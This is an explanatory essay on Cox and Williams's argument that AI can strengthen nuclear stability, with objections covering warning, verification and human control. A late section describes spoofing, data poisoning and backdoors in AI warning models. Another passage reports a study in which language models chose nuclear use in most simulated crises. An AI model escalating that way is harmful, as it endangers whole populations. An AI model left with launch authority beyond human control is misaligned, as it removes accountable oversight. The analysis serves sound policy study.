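# Cox and Williams on How Artificial Intelligence Could Strengthen Nuclear Stability

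## Nuclear warning, strategic stability and the dispute over AI

"The Unavoidable Technology: How Artificial Intelligence Can Strengthen Nuclear Stability" is a March 2021 article by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams in the policy journal *The Washington Quarterly*. Cox and Williams argue that artificial intelligence (AI) can strengthen stability between nuclear powers by improving the systems that warn of attack, carry communications, help leaders weigh their options and check compliance with arms control agreements. Their condition is that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

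Cox and Williams both came to AI from nuclear policy. Cox had been director of nuclear policy at NATO since 2018, according to Morgan and Péczeli's *Europe's Evolving Deterrence Discourse* (2021), after directing arms control policy at the US National Security Council. Jim Stokes held the NATO post from November 2023 to December 2025, according to Pacific Forum's *Jim Stokes*. The speakers' list for the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2025) gives Cox's title as director of defense plans and policy at the US mission to NATO, but her biography there still describes her old job. Williams was teaching at King's College London and on a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when the article came out. In May 2022, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington announced her appointment as director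 of its Project on Nuclear Issues (CSIS 2022). She still held that post in November 2026, according to her CSIS staff page, *Heather Williams*.

### Strategic stability

"Stability" in the title is a technical term. In the narrow sense, strategic stability means that no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. More broadly, it means the absence of military conflict between nuclear powers. Scholars have never agreed on one definition, as Johnson observes in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020), though Johnson's own is close to the narrow sense. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a stable situation can still end in war. Stability removes the pressure to attack out of fear that the other side is about to, but a government may still decide that its core interests leave it no other course.

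That pressure depends mostly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a balance is stable only if neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's means of striking back.

Suppose a state keeps its whole arsenal at a few bases, and its rival knows where they are. In a crisis, the rival has a reason to attack, because a successful strike would leave the state nothing to retaliate with. The state has a reason to fire early, because its weapons may be destroyed if it waits. Each side can also work out the other's reasoning, which gives it another reason to hurry. If the state moves part of its arsenal onto submarines that nobody can find, the rival gains nothing by destroying the bases, because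 the state could still retaliate, and the state loses little by waiting.

When both sides have forces of this kind, strategists call the situation mutually assured destruction. Horowitz and colleagues credit it with leading the United States and the Soviet Union to rely less on pre-emptive attack in their war plans. Submarines and mobile missile launchers matter so much to the AI debate because they are the forces most likely to survive a first strike.

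Second-strike capability also determines how much a state has to rely on warning. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait to see whether an alarm is real, until warheads land if necessary. A government without that confidence may plan to launch on warning, firing its own missiles before the incoming ones arrive, based only on sensor data.

### From sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and give orders to nuclear forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025), a survey by a retired Air Force general. Early warning, the first stage of NC3, consists of the satellites, radars and analysts that detect a missile launch and judge whether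 it is an attack.

In the American system, the first sign of a missile attack would come from satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within a minute or so of launch. The satellites can follow the missile only for the few minutes its motor burns. The warheads then coast through space, and ground radars detect them when they rise above the horizon. Because the radars work on a different physical principle from the satellites, something that fools one kind of sensor will probably not fool the other.

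In the next stage, assessment, computers combine the readings and estimate how many missiles are in flight and where they will land. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian headquarters that watches for air and missile attack, then judge whether the equipment is working and how confident they are that the attack is real. If the threat looks serious, they bring senior commanders, and eventually the president, into a conference call. The president hears the assessment and the options for a response, then decides.

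An order to launch goes out as a coded Emergency Action Message. Horowitz notes that a human has to start this step, but the system then delivers the order automatically to commanders in the field. Crews check that the codes are authentic, then fire.

By the usual estimate, an intercontinental missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Detection and assessment take several of those minutes, and sending and carrying out an order takes several more. A president who wanted to launch before impact might have ten minutes or fewer to decide, and less still if the missile came from a submarine near the coast. These figures apply to the worst case. Shanahan also says leaders would have only minutes for launch on warning, but points out that they could have days or weeks in other crises.

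The people who run this chain must ensure that the weapons always work when a legitimate order comes and never go off without one. Horowitz and colleagues call this the always-never dilemma and cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgment that no organization can fully satisfy both requirements. For example, a lock that opens only with a code from the capital will stop a rogue officer, but it will also leave the country unable to use its weapons if an attack destroys the capital before anyone sends the code.

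A warning system can produce a false positive, which warns of an attack that is not happening, or a false negative, which fails to warn of a real one. With a given set of sensors, lowering the threshold for an alarm will catch more real launches but also produce more false positives. Governments weigh the two errors differently. Johnson reports that China has put a priority on avoiding false negatives because it doubts that its warning system could cope with a disarming American strike.

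How likely an alarm is to be real depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in a million, the sensors would detect 99 percent of attacks, and they raise a false alarm on one night in 10,000. Over a million nights, there would be about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so an officer should put the chance that any given alarm is real at about 1 percent. If a grave crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in 100, an alarm from the same equipment would have about a 99 percent chance of being real. Operators want a second, independent sensor to confirm the first because a false alarm is most believable when it would do the most harm.

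### Two false alarms

In the early hours of June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, the Nebraska headquarters that controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Seconds later it showed many more. The command ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Its duty officers also telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of an attack. The display in Nebraska cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched ones. The displays did not match each other or the satellite and radar readings, so the officers concluded that the alarm was false and stood the crews down.

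The fault came back on June 6, and engineers traced it to a failed integrated circuit, worth less than a dollar, in a computer that passed NORAD's warning data to other headquarters. The computer constantly sent test messages to show that the line was working. These messages had the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the failed circuit turned some of the zeros into twos.

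The other alarm came at a worse time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites signaled the launch of five American intercontinental missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed the words for "launch" and "missile strike," and the system gave the warning its highest confidence rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer responsible for alerting the leadership, reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

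Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and, as Horowitz and colleagues recount, spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut." He also doubted the warning because the system was new and he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars, which would have picked up real warheads some minutes later, found nothing. Soviet investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that made the satellite's sensors register it as rocket exhaust.

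Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because a report of an attack would still have had to pass through Petrov's superiors, who could also have waited for the radars. Nobody knows what they would have done. The comparison with 1980 supports a narrower claim, that for the first few minutes in 1983 the only check was a person with an idea of what a real attack should look like. In 1980 the sensors were right and a part further down the line failed, so a telephone call was enough to expose the error. In 1983 the satellite data were wrong, and nothing on the screen contradicted them. Horowitz and colleagues say Petrov resisted automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants.

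### Rules and learned patterns

Neither alarm involved AI as most people now use the term. Cold War warning computers followed if-then rules that engineers had written by hand. Horowitz and colleagues class such programs as "first wave" AI, while Horowitz, writing alone in 2026, says the Cold War systems did not involve AI at all. The disagreement is only about the label, but it can mislead a reader who sees the claim that AI has, or has not, been part of nuclear warning for decades.

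Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet retaliation system, shows how much of a nuclear response a chain of rules could handle. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched the system on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but each step described here is a rule that a person could read and dispute in advance.

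Programs of this kind are reliable where designers can foresee the situations that will arise, as they largely can for an airliner's autopilot. They do badly in unforeseen situations, as when sunlight struck cloud at an unlucky angle.

In machine learning, engineers collect a large set of examples, often labelled, instead of writing a rule for telling a missile launch from a bright cloud. An algorithm then adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The model can then classify new images, usually with a confidence score. In deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, the model is a neural network with many layers, and its internal numbers seldom form a rule that a person could read.

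A model trained on enough pictures of sunlit cloud might have rejected the 1983 signal, but with too few it might have confirmed the signal with a high confidence score. Training a model for nuclear warning is difficult because there is no stock of recorded nuclear attacks, so developers would have to use simulated ones, as Horowitz points out.

Cox and Williams's 2021 article predates ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. The large language models behind such chatbots have since become one of the main worries in the debate on nuclear risk.

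By about 2021, scholars of the subject fell roughly into two camps. Schwartz and Horowitz name Christopher Chyba, James Johnson and Andrew Futter among those who consider AI and other emerging technologies destabilizing. They name Cox and Williams, along with Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, among those who see stabilizing effects. Johnson's article also appeared in *The Washington Quarterly*, a year before Cox and Williams's. Not everyone fit neatly into one camp. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green spent much of their 2019 paper on the dangers of automation, and in August 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021), a Washington nonprofit, declined to call AI in nuclear-weapon systems either good or bad overall.

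## What Cox and Williams argue

The article's title states its premise, that AI is an "unavoidable technology." If so, governments gain little by debating whether to use AI in nuclear weapons systems at all, and have to decide which uses to adopt and which to refuse. In a brief summary, Schwartz and Horowitz report that Cox and Williams favor using AI to make early warning more accurate, search a state's own NC3 for vulnerabilities, improve nuclear decision-making, and solve verification problems in arms control. Other writers have explained in more detail how each use might work.

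The Nuclear Threat Initiative shared Cox and Williams's premise, writing in the same year that AI in nuclear-weapon systems "appears inevitable." Shanahan's reason is that a great many ordinary military networks and sensors feed into NC3 or could connect to it. AI that an air force buys for conventional war can therefore affect nuclear warning, even if nobody chose to put it there. By February 2026, participants in a Washington roundtable were treating AI's presence in parts of NC3 as a fact. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they thought it more useful to ask which uses raise or lower the risk than to be for or against AI.

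However, the premise supports less than the title suggests. Even if AI is bound to appear somewhere in the nuclear enterprise, it doesn't follow that any particular use is unavoidable, and Cox and Williams themselves want governments to refuse one use. Each of the four uses therefore needs its own justification.

### Early warning

Better warning would produce fewer false positives, so leaders would face fewer occasions to retaliate against an attack that was not happening. It would also produce fewer false negatives, which would make a surprise attack less likely to succeed and give a rival less reason to try one. Schwartz and Horowitz add that more accurate and timely detection could give leaders more time to consider a response. They cite the pessimist Andrew Futter, among others, for the gain in accuracy, so the two camps overlap on this point. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*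 (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, likewise predicts that better warning will reduce nuclear risk if governments implement it properly.

Austin Long, a nuclear policy scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable that AI could compare a new signal with records of past missile launches and quickly add intelligence on the adversary's readiness and patrols. Petrov supplied this kind of context from memory in 1983. Long expects the risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with the risk in the existing semi-automated system, though he offers no measurements.

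Suppose, in the earlier hypothetical example, that AI cut false alarms from one night in 10,000 to one in 100,000 and missed no more attacks than before. Over a million quiet nights, there would be about ten false alarms instead of 100. But in a crisis where the chance of attack was one in 100, an officer should think an alarm 99.9 percent likely to be real, up from 99 percent, so the remaining false alarms would be harder to doubt.

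More accurate warning adds to stability only if leaders keep waiting for confirmation and can safely do so. A government that plans to launch on warning gains the most from fewer false alarms, but it also has the least margin for error when one still occurs. Reducing false negatives deters a surprise attack only if the rival knows that detection has improved. An attacker who wrongly believes that its missiles will go undetected may still launch them.

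### Communications

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Cox and Williams suggest that a state could strengthen its communications by using AI to search its own NC3 for flaws and repair them before an attacker can exploit them. The Federation of American Scientists lists this kind of search among the lower-risk applications that governments should try early.

Reliable communications between leaders and their nuclear forces strengthen stability because leaders can still order retaliation after an attack. Otherwise, an attacker might be able to prevent retaliation by cutting leaders off from their forces, without destroying the forces themselves. Leaders who trust that an order will get through after an attack also have less reason to send it early or to give commanders advance authority to fire.

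Others have proposed different ways to achieve the same result. Long suggests that AI could find new routes for Emergency Action Messages when an attack has damaged the usual ones. Saltini (2023), in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, collects similar ideas from British writing on the subject. These include using machine learning against cyberattacks and jamming, and keeping long-endurance drones in the air as relays when satellite links fail.

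This depends on the defender fixing flaws faster than an attacker finds them, and the attacker can use AI too. Saltini quotes a passage that warns of attacks probing for weaknesses faster than human-monitored systems could defend against. The defender has an advantage because it knows its own system and can search it at leisure. But engineers must then change a system that has to work at every moment, and test the change. Until they finish, their list of unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to a spy.

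### Decision support

The third benefit is the vaguest. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that Cox and Williams expect AI to enhance nuclear decision-making, which could mean anything from filing records faster to advising the president.

Long describes a series of steps that starts from the decision aid American presidents already have, a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. The first step would put the same pages on a tablet. Later versions might show them in three dimensions, link them to databases, or infer from a president's queries what he or she was looking for. The most advanced versions would recommend courses of action and list the pros and cons, as human advisers do. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk, because so little is known about how advanced AI affects human judgment.

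Decision support could make war less likely by giving leaders better information or more time. According to a passage in Saltini's survey, more complex modelling could lead to better-informed decisions and so to less miscalculation. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), who writes for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the US military to use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. But Peters thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. Cox and Williams took a similar position five years earlier.

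Better information is stabilizing only if it gives leaders reasons for restraint. An accurate picture of a crisis may show that the other side's military exercise is only an exercise, but it may also show that the other side's missiles are exposed and that now is the time to strike them.

Saving time is just as uncertain a benefit. If software takes two minutes off the assessment of an attack, the president could have two more minutes to think, or the staff could ask for a decision two minutes sooner. At the roundtable, one panelist argued that delay can itself calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy and other human contact. The president will get the extra minutes only if someone writes that requirement into the procedures and resists the pressure to seek a faster decision instead.

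### Verification

Arms control is the least disputed of the four areas, or at least the least discussed. In February 2025, Herbert Lin (2025) used a chatbot to search for work published since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons. Lin found that views were mostly negative, leaving aside US military sources and applications to arms control.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite Cox and Williams's example of using satellite imagery to identify nuclear production facilities and deployments. If each side can see that the other is keeping to agreed limits, neither has to arm for the worst case. A government tempted to cheat also has to consider the risk of being caught.

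The problem has become more pressing since 2021. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and used on-site inspections to check compliance. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A few months before it expired, in the Federation of American Scientists report *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) proposed keeping the treaty's central limits and checking them from space.

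Cox and Williams call their method "cooperative technical means." Under older treaties, each side watched with its own satellites and promised not to obstruct the other's. Their plan would also have each side make its weapons easier for the other to see, for example by opening silo doors when a satellite is due overhead or painting identifying codes on its bombers.

AI would do two main jobs, the first of which is counting. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they can take images at night and through cloud. An algorithm would search their images of an air base, then detect, classify and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the codes on the aircraft. Morić and Korda illustrate the radar step with images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in which software picked out and classified airplanes and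 helicopters.

The second job is to watch warhead storage sites. Radar measures distance precisely, so comparing two passes can reveal slight changes in the ground, including vehicle tracks. An algorithm would alert inspectors to unusual activity. To make the signal clearer, the host could lay metal chains across the access roads, which trucks would move but wind would not.

Much of this can be done without AI. Digging a single American Minuteman silo produced about 40,000 cubic feet of earth, which is hard to hide from a satellite. Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* that open-source researchers found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. AI mainly helps analysts keep up with the volume of images. Long notes that the US agency responsible for satellite intelligence already uses machine learning for much of its first look at images, because there are too many for people to handle.

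The plan also has gaps that better software would not close. Satellite images can show how many re-entry vehicles an exposed missile carries, but not which are warheads and which are decoys, so the count gives only an upper limit on warheads. A few hidden weapons might also escape notice. Morić and Korda accept that their system would at first be less likely to catch violations than one with on-site inspections. They are more confident about catching large violations, with some reason. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation, the US State Department still judged with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits.

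To be stabilizing, verification must also let a state count its rival's weapons without helping it destroy them. This is hardest with mobile launchers, which survive by being difficult to find. Morić and Korda propose that each side display its launchers, with markings, while they are at base, and be allowed to hide or remove simple site markings when the launchers go on patrol. The inspecting side would get a count without a running record of where each launcher is, though it could still use its other satellites to look for them.

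Finding secret production is harder than counting known forces. Allison and Herzog (2025) cite Cox and Williams among earlier work on AI and nuclear risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, they describe a contest between detection and concealment. The organization that monitors for nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. But nuclear sites remain difficult to detect automatically when a state disguises them, and AI could also supply expertise that a secret weapons program would otherwise have to recruit.

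Allison and Herzog express the balance as a simple difference:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P is a proliferator's ability to avoid detection at time t, D is the international community's ability to detect, and RAI stands for "Relative Advantage Index." Cox and Williams start P at 20 and D at 50, which makes the index −30 and reflects the common view that detectors are ahead today. P follows an S-shaped curve, rising fast before it levels off, because commercial demand drives the underlying technology. D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991.

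If D stayed constant, P would have to grow to only two and a half times its starting value to erase the lead. The scales are abstract, and Allison and Herzog offer the model as an aid to thinking, so it can't be used to predict whether or when that will happen. It does show that a better detector is not enough if concealment improves faster. On this evidence, Cox and Williams's case for verification is stronger for deployed forces than for hidden production.

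### The human decision

In a passage on page 79 of the article that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, Cox and Williams argue that there should always be a human in the loop for the "targeting and employment of nuclear weapons," however useful AI may be elsewhere in nuclear deterrence. "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making," they write. They believe the consequences are so grave that accountable humans must make the moral and ethical judgment.

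This objection concerns responsibility. Even a flawless system could not be held responsible for the deaths it caused, so better technology would not weaken the objection.

Two other American scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, had come to a very different conclusion in 2019. As Schwartz and Horowitz report it, the pair argued that new weapons, including hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones, leave so little time to respond that a first strike might cripple American NC3 before anyone could order retaliation. The United States might therefore need what Lowther and McGiffin called "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence," because a rival certain of retaliation would have no reason to strike first.

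That argument is coherent in the narrow sense of strategic stability. It also addresses the danger that leaders may have too little time, which better warning is supposed to ease. Cox and Williams would use AI to help a person decide, whereas Lowther and McGiffin would use it to ensure retaliation even if no person could decide. Few scholars have followed Lowther and McGiffin. Schwartz and Horowitz find that nearly all scholars, including the relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing humans from decisions on nuclear use.

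Long points out that states also have older ways to address the same fear. They can delegate authority to lower commanders or make sure that their civilian leadership has clear successors, and the United States has at various times done both. The Soviet Union, which had neither clear succession nor much trust between civilians and the military, built Perimeter. Long suggests that a leader in a similar position today might be drawn to an AI that imitated the leader's own decisions.

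Cox and Williams's rule clearly excludes such a machine, but it is less clear what the rule allows, particularly in targeting. According to Long, much American targeting already uses satellite images sorted with the help of machine learning, so the rule can hardly mean that AI must play no part. It more plausibly means that a person must choose the target and answer for the choice. Governments have not settled the matter either. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds no shared understanding of "human-in-the-loop" or "human control."

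## Objections from theory and past failures, and the replies

James Johnson argued in 2020, before Cox and Williams's article appeared, that AI destabilizes nuclear deterrence. He worries that AI will make other weapons faster and more accurate, especially conventional weapons that can attack an enemy's nuclear forces. Leaders facing such weapons would have less time to decide and more reason to fear waiting. Johnson doubts that AI would upset the nuclear balance on its own.

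Johnson argues largely by analogy with older automation. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe out about a trillion dollars within minutes. Market authorities can enforce shared rules, but nobody could order a halt if the automated systems of two rival militaries began reacting to each other. Johnson's other example is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to notify leaders of an American first strike. Its input data were often biased, so its results deepened the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. Johnson also points out that people seldom make the same mistake in the same way, whereas AI systems might all fail at once and go on failing.

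Johnson thinks politics makes these dangers worse. Chinese analysts tend to trust that their country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first will keep a conventional war from turning nuclear. Yet American forces in such a war would have a strong incentive to attack China's mobile missiles and their command systems, and Beijing could mistake that for the start of a nuclear strike.

Johnson grants that AI could correct some human failings, such as groupthink. But he thinks better intelligence would be stabilizing only if all sides had equal access to it, trusted its accuracy and had benign intentions. That standard seems too strict for early warning. A country whose satellites no longer register sunlit clouds as missiles will have fewer false alarms, whatever its rival's satellites can do. The standard is more reasonable for surveillance of the rival's own forces, because the rival can become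 less secure as the country learns more about them.

### The 2025 debate

In January 2025, Williams moderated a public debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3. The transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), contains no mention of her article with Cox. Sarah Mineiro, a space policy specialist who had worked at the Pentagon, spoke for the motion. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Horowitz, spoke against it.

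The format assigned them these sides, so their speeches don't fully show what they believe. Mineiro called her own position "probably a little exaggerated." She would allow AI in almost all of NC3, but would not give it authority to release nuclear weapons automatically. Scharre called AI "completely unreliable" and dismissed as a fantasy the idea that it would make the nuclear enterprise more resilient. But a year earlier, he and Michael Depp had written the CNAS commentary that was hopeful about early warning, and had also said that AI could make second-strike forces more resilient. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work on cybersecurity for NC3 continued.

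### No nuclear war to learn from

Scharre argued that the lack of real nuclear attacks to train on is a problem because AI performs poorly in situations unlike its training data. A warning system might work well through years of peace, so that its operators come to trust it, and then fail in the first real crisis.

Realistic data would not always help. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin describes a false alarm in November 1979 that began when a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer. A good training tape contains the sensor readings that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI judging from the sensors alone would almost certainly have reported an attack. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to see the mistake.

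Mineiro conceded the shortage of data, but she wanted AI for narrower jobs, such as recognizing patterns, classifying objects and calculating flight paths. Some of these jobs have data. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller's 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that records of ballistic missile launches exist. Engineers could supplement them for newer missiles by modeling how the rocket fuel burns. Much less data exists for hypersonic missiles, which maneuver in flight. Scharre made a similar distinction at the CSIS debate. He accepted software that identifies a mobile missile launcher, but thought it would be "a terrible application" to have AI predict a surprise attack. The lack of data is therefore a strong objection to using AI to judge an enemy's intentions, but a much weaker one to using it to detect a launch.

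Some of Scharre's claims about the technology are out of date. He said that humans can respond flexibly to new conditions and AI can't. That is no longer true in general, because the leading models of late 2026 solve many problems unlike any they have seen. The US military has also used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran, according to Scharre and Depp. But nobody can stage a real nuclear crisis to test how a more capable model would perform in one. Greater capability also doesn't guarantee restraint. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models chose nuclear use in 95 percent of simulated crises.

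### Human control in name only

Cox and Williams rely on a human decision to contain the risks of AI. Scharre's counterexample is the Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. People were nominally in control, but they were operating a highly automated system they didn't understand, in conditions it handled badly. Horowitz treats the shootdowns as a case of automation bias, in which operators had false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

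Lin imagines a nuclear version in which AI handles every step from the satellites and radars to a high-confidence recommendation, and the leader then decides. This arrangement has a human in the loop, but the leader can base the decision only on what the AI supplies.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. At the debate, Mineiro said that the person who makes the decision should answer for it. Williams asked whether one could always trace who was ultimately responsible if AI had contributed to a decision that went wrong. "No," Mineiro said. "You would not." That answer is awkward for Cox and Williams, because their case for having a human decide depends on accountability.

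One reply is that people working without AI have a poor record too. Scharre himself recounted that in 2007 the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and unknowingly flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Chris Andrews, the debate's discussant, suggested that an automated reminder might have helped, and Scharre agreed that such simple checks could be useful.

Horowitz replies more generally that automation bias may be a passing stage. People often trust a new technology too much at first. After some disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves, and with experience their trust comes to match its performance. Too little trust is also dangerous, because officers might ignore software that had correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz suggests that training can help people reach the right level of trust sooner, and that slightly too much suspicion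 may even be useful in missile warning.

People usually learn how far to trust a machine by watching it fail. Scharre made this point about self-driving cars, which have improved through driving on real roads and having accidents. Nuclear officers, however, would have to learn mostly from exercises.

An invented example shows how much depends on trust. Suppose a warning system assesses 1,000 ambiguous events a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack, and detects 99 percent of attacks. If it mistakes 0.1 percent of harmless events for attacks, it will raise about one false alarm a year. Now suppose AI cuts that rate to 0.001 percent, so that there is only about one false alarm a century. The chance that any given alarm is real is then:

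(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.09

Even with the better system, an alarm would be false about ten times in eleven.

The risk of a mistaken launch is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one. If the old system gave one false alarm a year and leaders acted on one in 10,000, they would launch by mistake about once in 10,000 years. If the new system gave only one false alarm a century, but leaders trusted it enough to act on one in 100, they would launch by mistake just as often.

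Sensible leaders could come close to this extreme without any automation bias. An alarm had about a one-in-1,000 chance of being real under the old system, and that chance is about 90 times higher under the new one. If leaders' readiness to act on an alarm rose in the same proportion, they would lose nearly all the benefit. They would keep it if they always waited for independent confirmation, so the rules for responding to an alarm matter as much as the software.

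Testers would also find it very hard to confirm an error rate of 0.001 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher, they would need about 300,000 harmless events in a row without a false alarm. At 1,000 events a year, that would take 300 years. They would therefore have to rely on simulated events, which brings back the problem of missing data.

### Less time to decide

Johnson fears that AI will speed up combat until commanders can't control or even follow it. This could affect nuclear weapons even if no AI were connected to them. Horowitz explains that a government might fear losing a conventional war before it had time to think. It could respond by planning to launch on warning, or by giving commanders advance authority to fire. Leaders in a hurry are also more likely to rely on intuition than to reason a problem through. Lin gives the example of an AI authorized to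 make non-nuclear attacks on satellites. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could see the attacks as a strategic threat.

Mineiro answered that software could identify and track a missile sooner, leaving the president more time to consider a response. Hruby and Miller suggest that analysts who had already seen preparations at a launch site could alert leaders as soon as a satellite detected a launch there, without waiting for another sensor to confirm it.

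However, leaders would spend the extra minutes discussing a warning that might be false. Scharre welcomed anything that would give leaders more time, but worried that an early prediction of doubtful accuracy would only add to the confusion. Hruby and Miller describe a similar trade-off for hypersonic missiles. The longer a system tracks one, the better it can predict the target, but the less time is left to respond.

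Mineiro's reply is reasonable for early warning, but it doesn't address the speed of conventional war. Horowitz points out that war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, which answers part of Johnson's concern. He adds that the argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems. Cox and Williams's rule doesn't help there, because it covers decisions on nuclear use and would not stop an AI from attacking satellites.

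### Fooling the system

An enemy could also attack the AI. Spoofing means feeding a working model false or subtly altered inputs. Researchers have shown that changes too small for a person to see can make a model misclassify an image. Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a model learns from. Scharre warned that poisoning can leave a backdoor in a system that otherwise appears to work normally.

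An attacker could use either method to conceal a launch or to invent one. A nuclear rival has a motive to conceal its own launch but much less reason to fake one, because doing so might provoke real retaliation. The greater risk from a rival is therefore probably a false negative. Hruby and Miller suggest that a third party might fake an attack as a diversion. A third party might not fear the retaliation.

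Cox and Williams recommend testing models against both kinds of attack before deployment, checking them continuously afterwards, and first gaining experience with AI in less dangerous military systems. They also expect AI to help defenders detect intrusions, which would improve stability if rivals became less confident that hacking would work. But in 2021 they judged that test methods for military AI were still at a very early stage.

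Keeping the older system running alongside the AI would also help. One of Lin's signs of a lower-risk use is that people can carry on competently if the AI fails. In missile warning, officers would need to see the satellite and radar readings separately, as well as any combined assessment. If they saw only a model's combined assessment, an attacker who fooled that model would defeat both sensors at once.

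### Exposing the other side's weapons

The last objection applies even to AI that works perfectly. Software that combines images from drones and satellites could help an attacker follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow seas could detect passing submarines. Hruby and Miller warn that countries with small arsenals might respond by building more weapons, planning to launch on warning or preparing to strike first. Scharre argued against AI at the CSIS debate but called tracking mobile launchers a "sensible application." *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2026 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, discusses the danger of an attack to cripple an opponent's nuclear forces.

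Horowitz replies that an attacker would have to not only find the launchers but also track all of them at once across a large country, pass their locations to its own forces and hit them before they moved. If the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, it would have only about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. Submarines are even harder to track, because underwater drones have little room for power and equipment and communicating underwater is difficult. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors.

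This is a good reason to doubt that a disarming strike would succeed, but it may not reassure the country that fears one. Hruby and Miller cite two RAND researchers, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who note that a tracking system can be destabilizing if others merely believe it works. A government with 50 launchers may also worry about how many would survive, since a rival with missile defenses might hope to intercept the missiles fired from the last few.

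### Positions between the camps

Hruby and Miller judge each application separately. They rate AI for reliable communications as the most beneficial and least risky use in NC3 and automated retaliation as the most dangerous, with early warning and decision support in between. They also find that each side can see the same use differently. If AI helped the United States track hypersonic missiles, Washington would see a gain in warning time, while Moscow would see a step toward shooting down weapons it built to get past American defenses.

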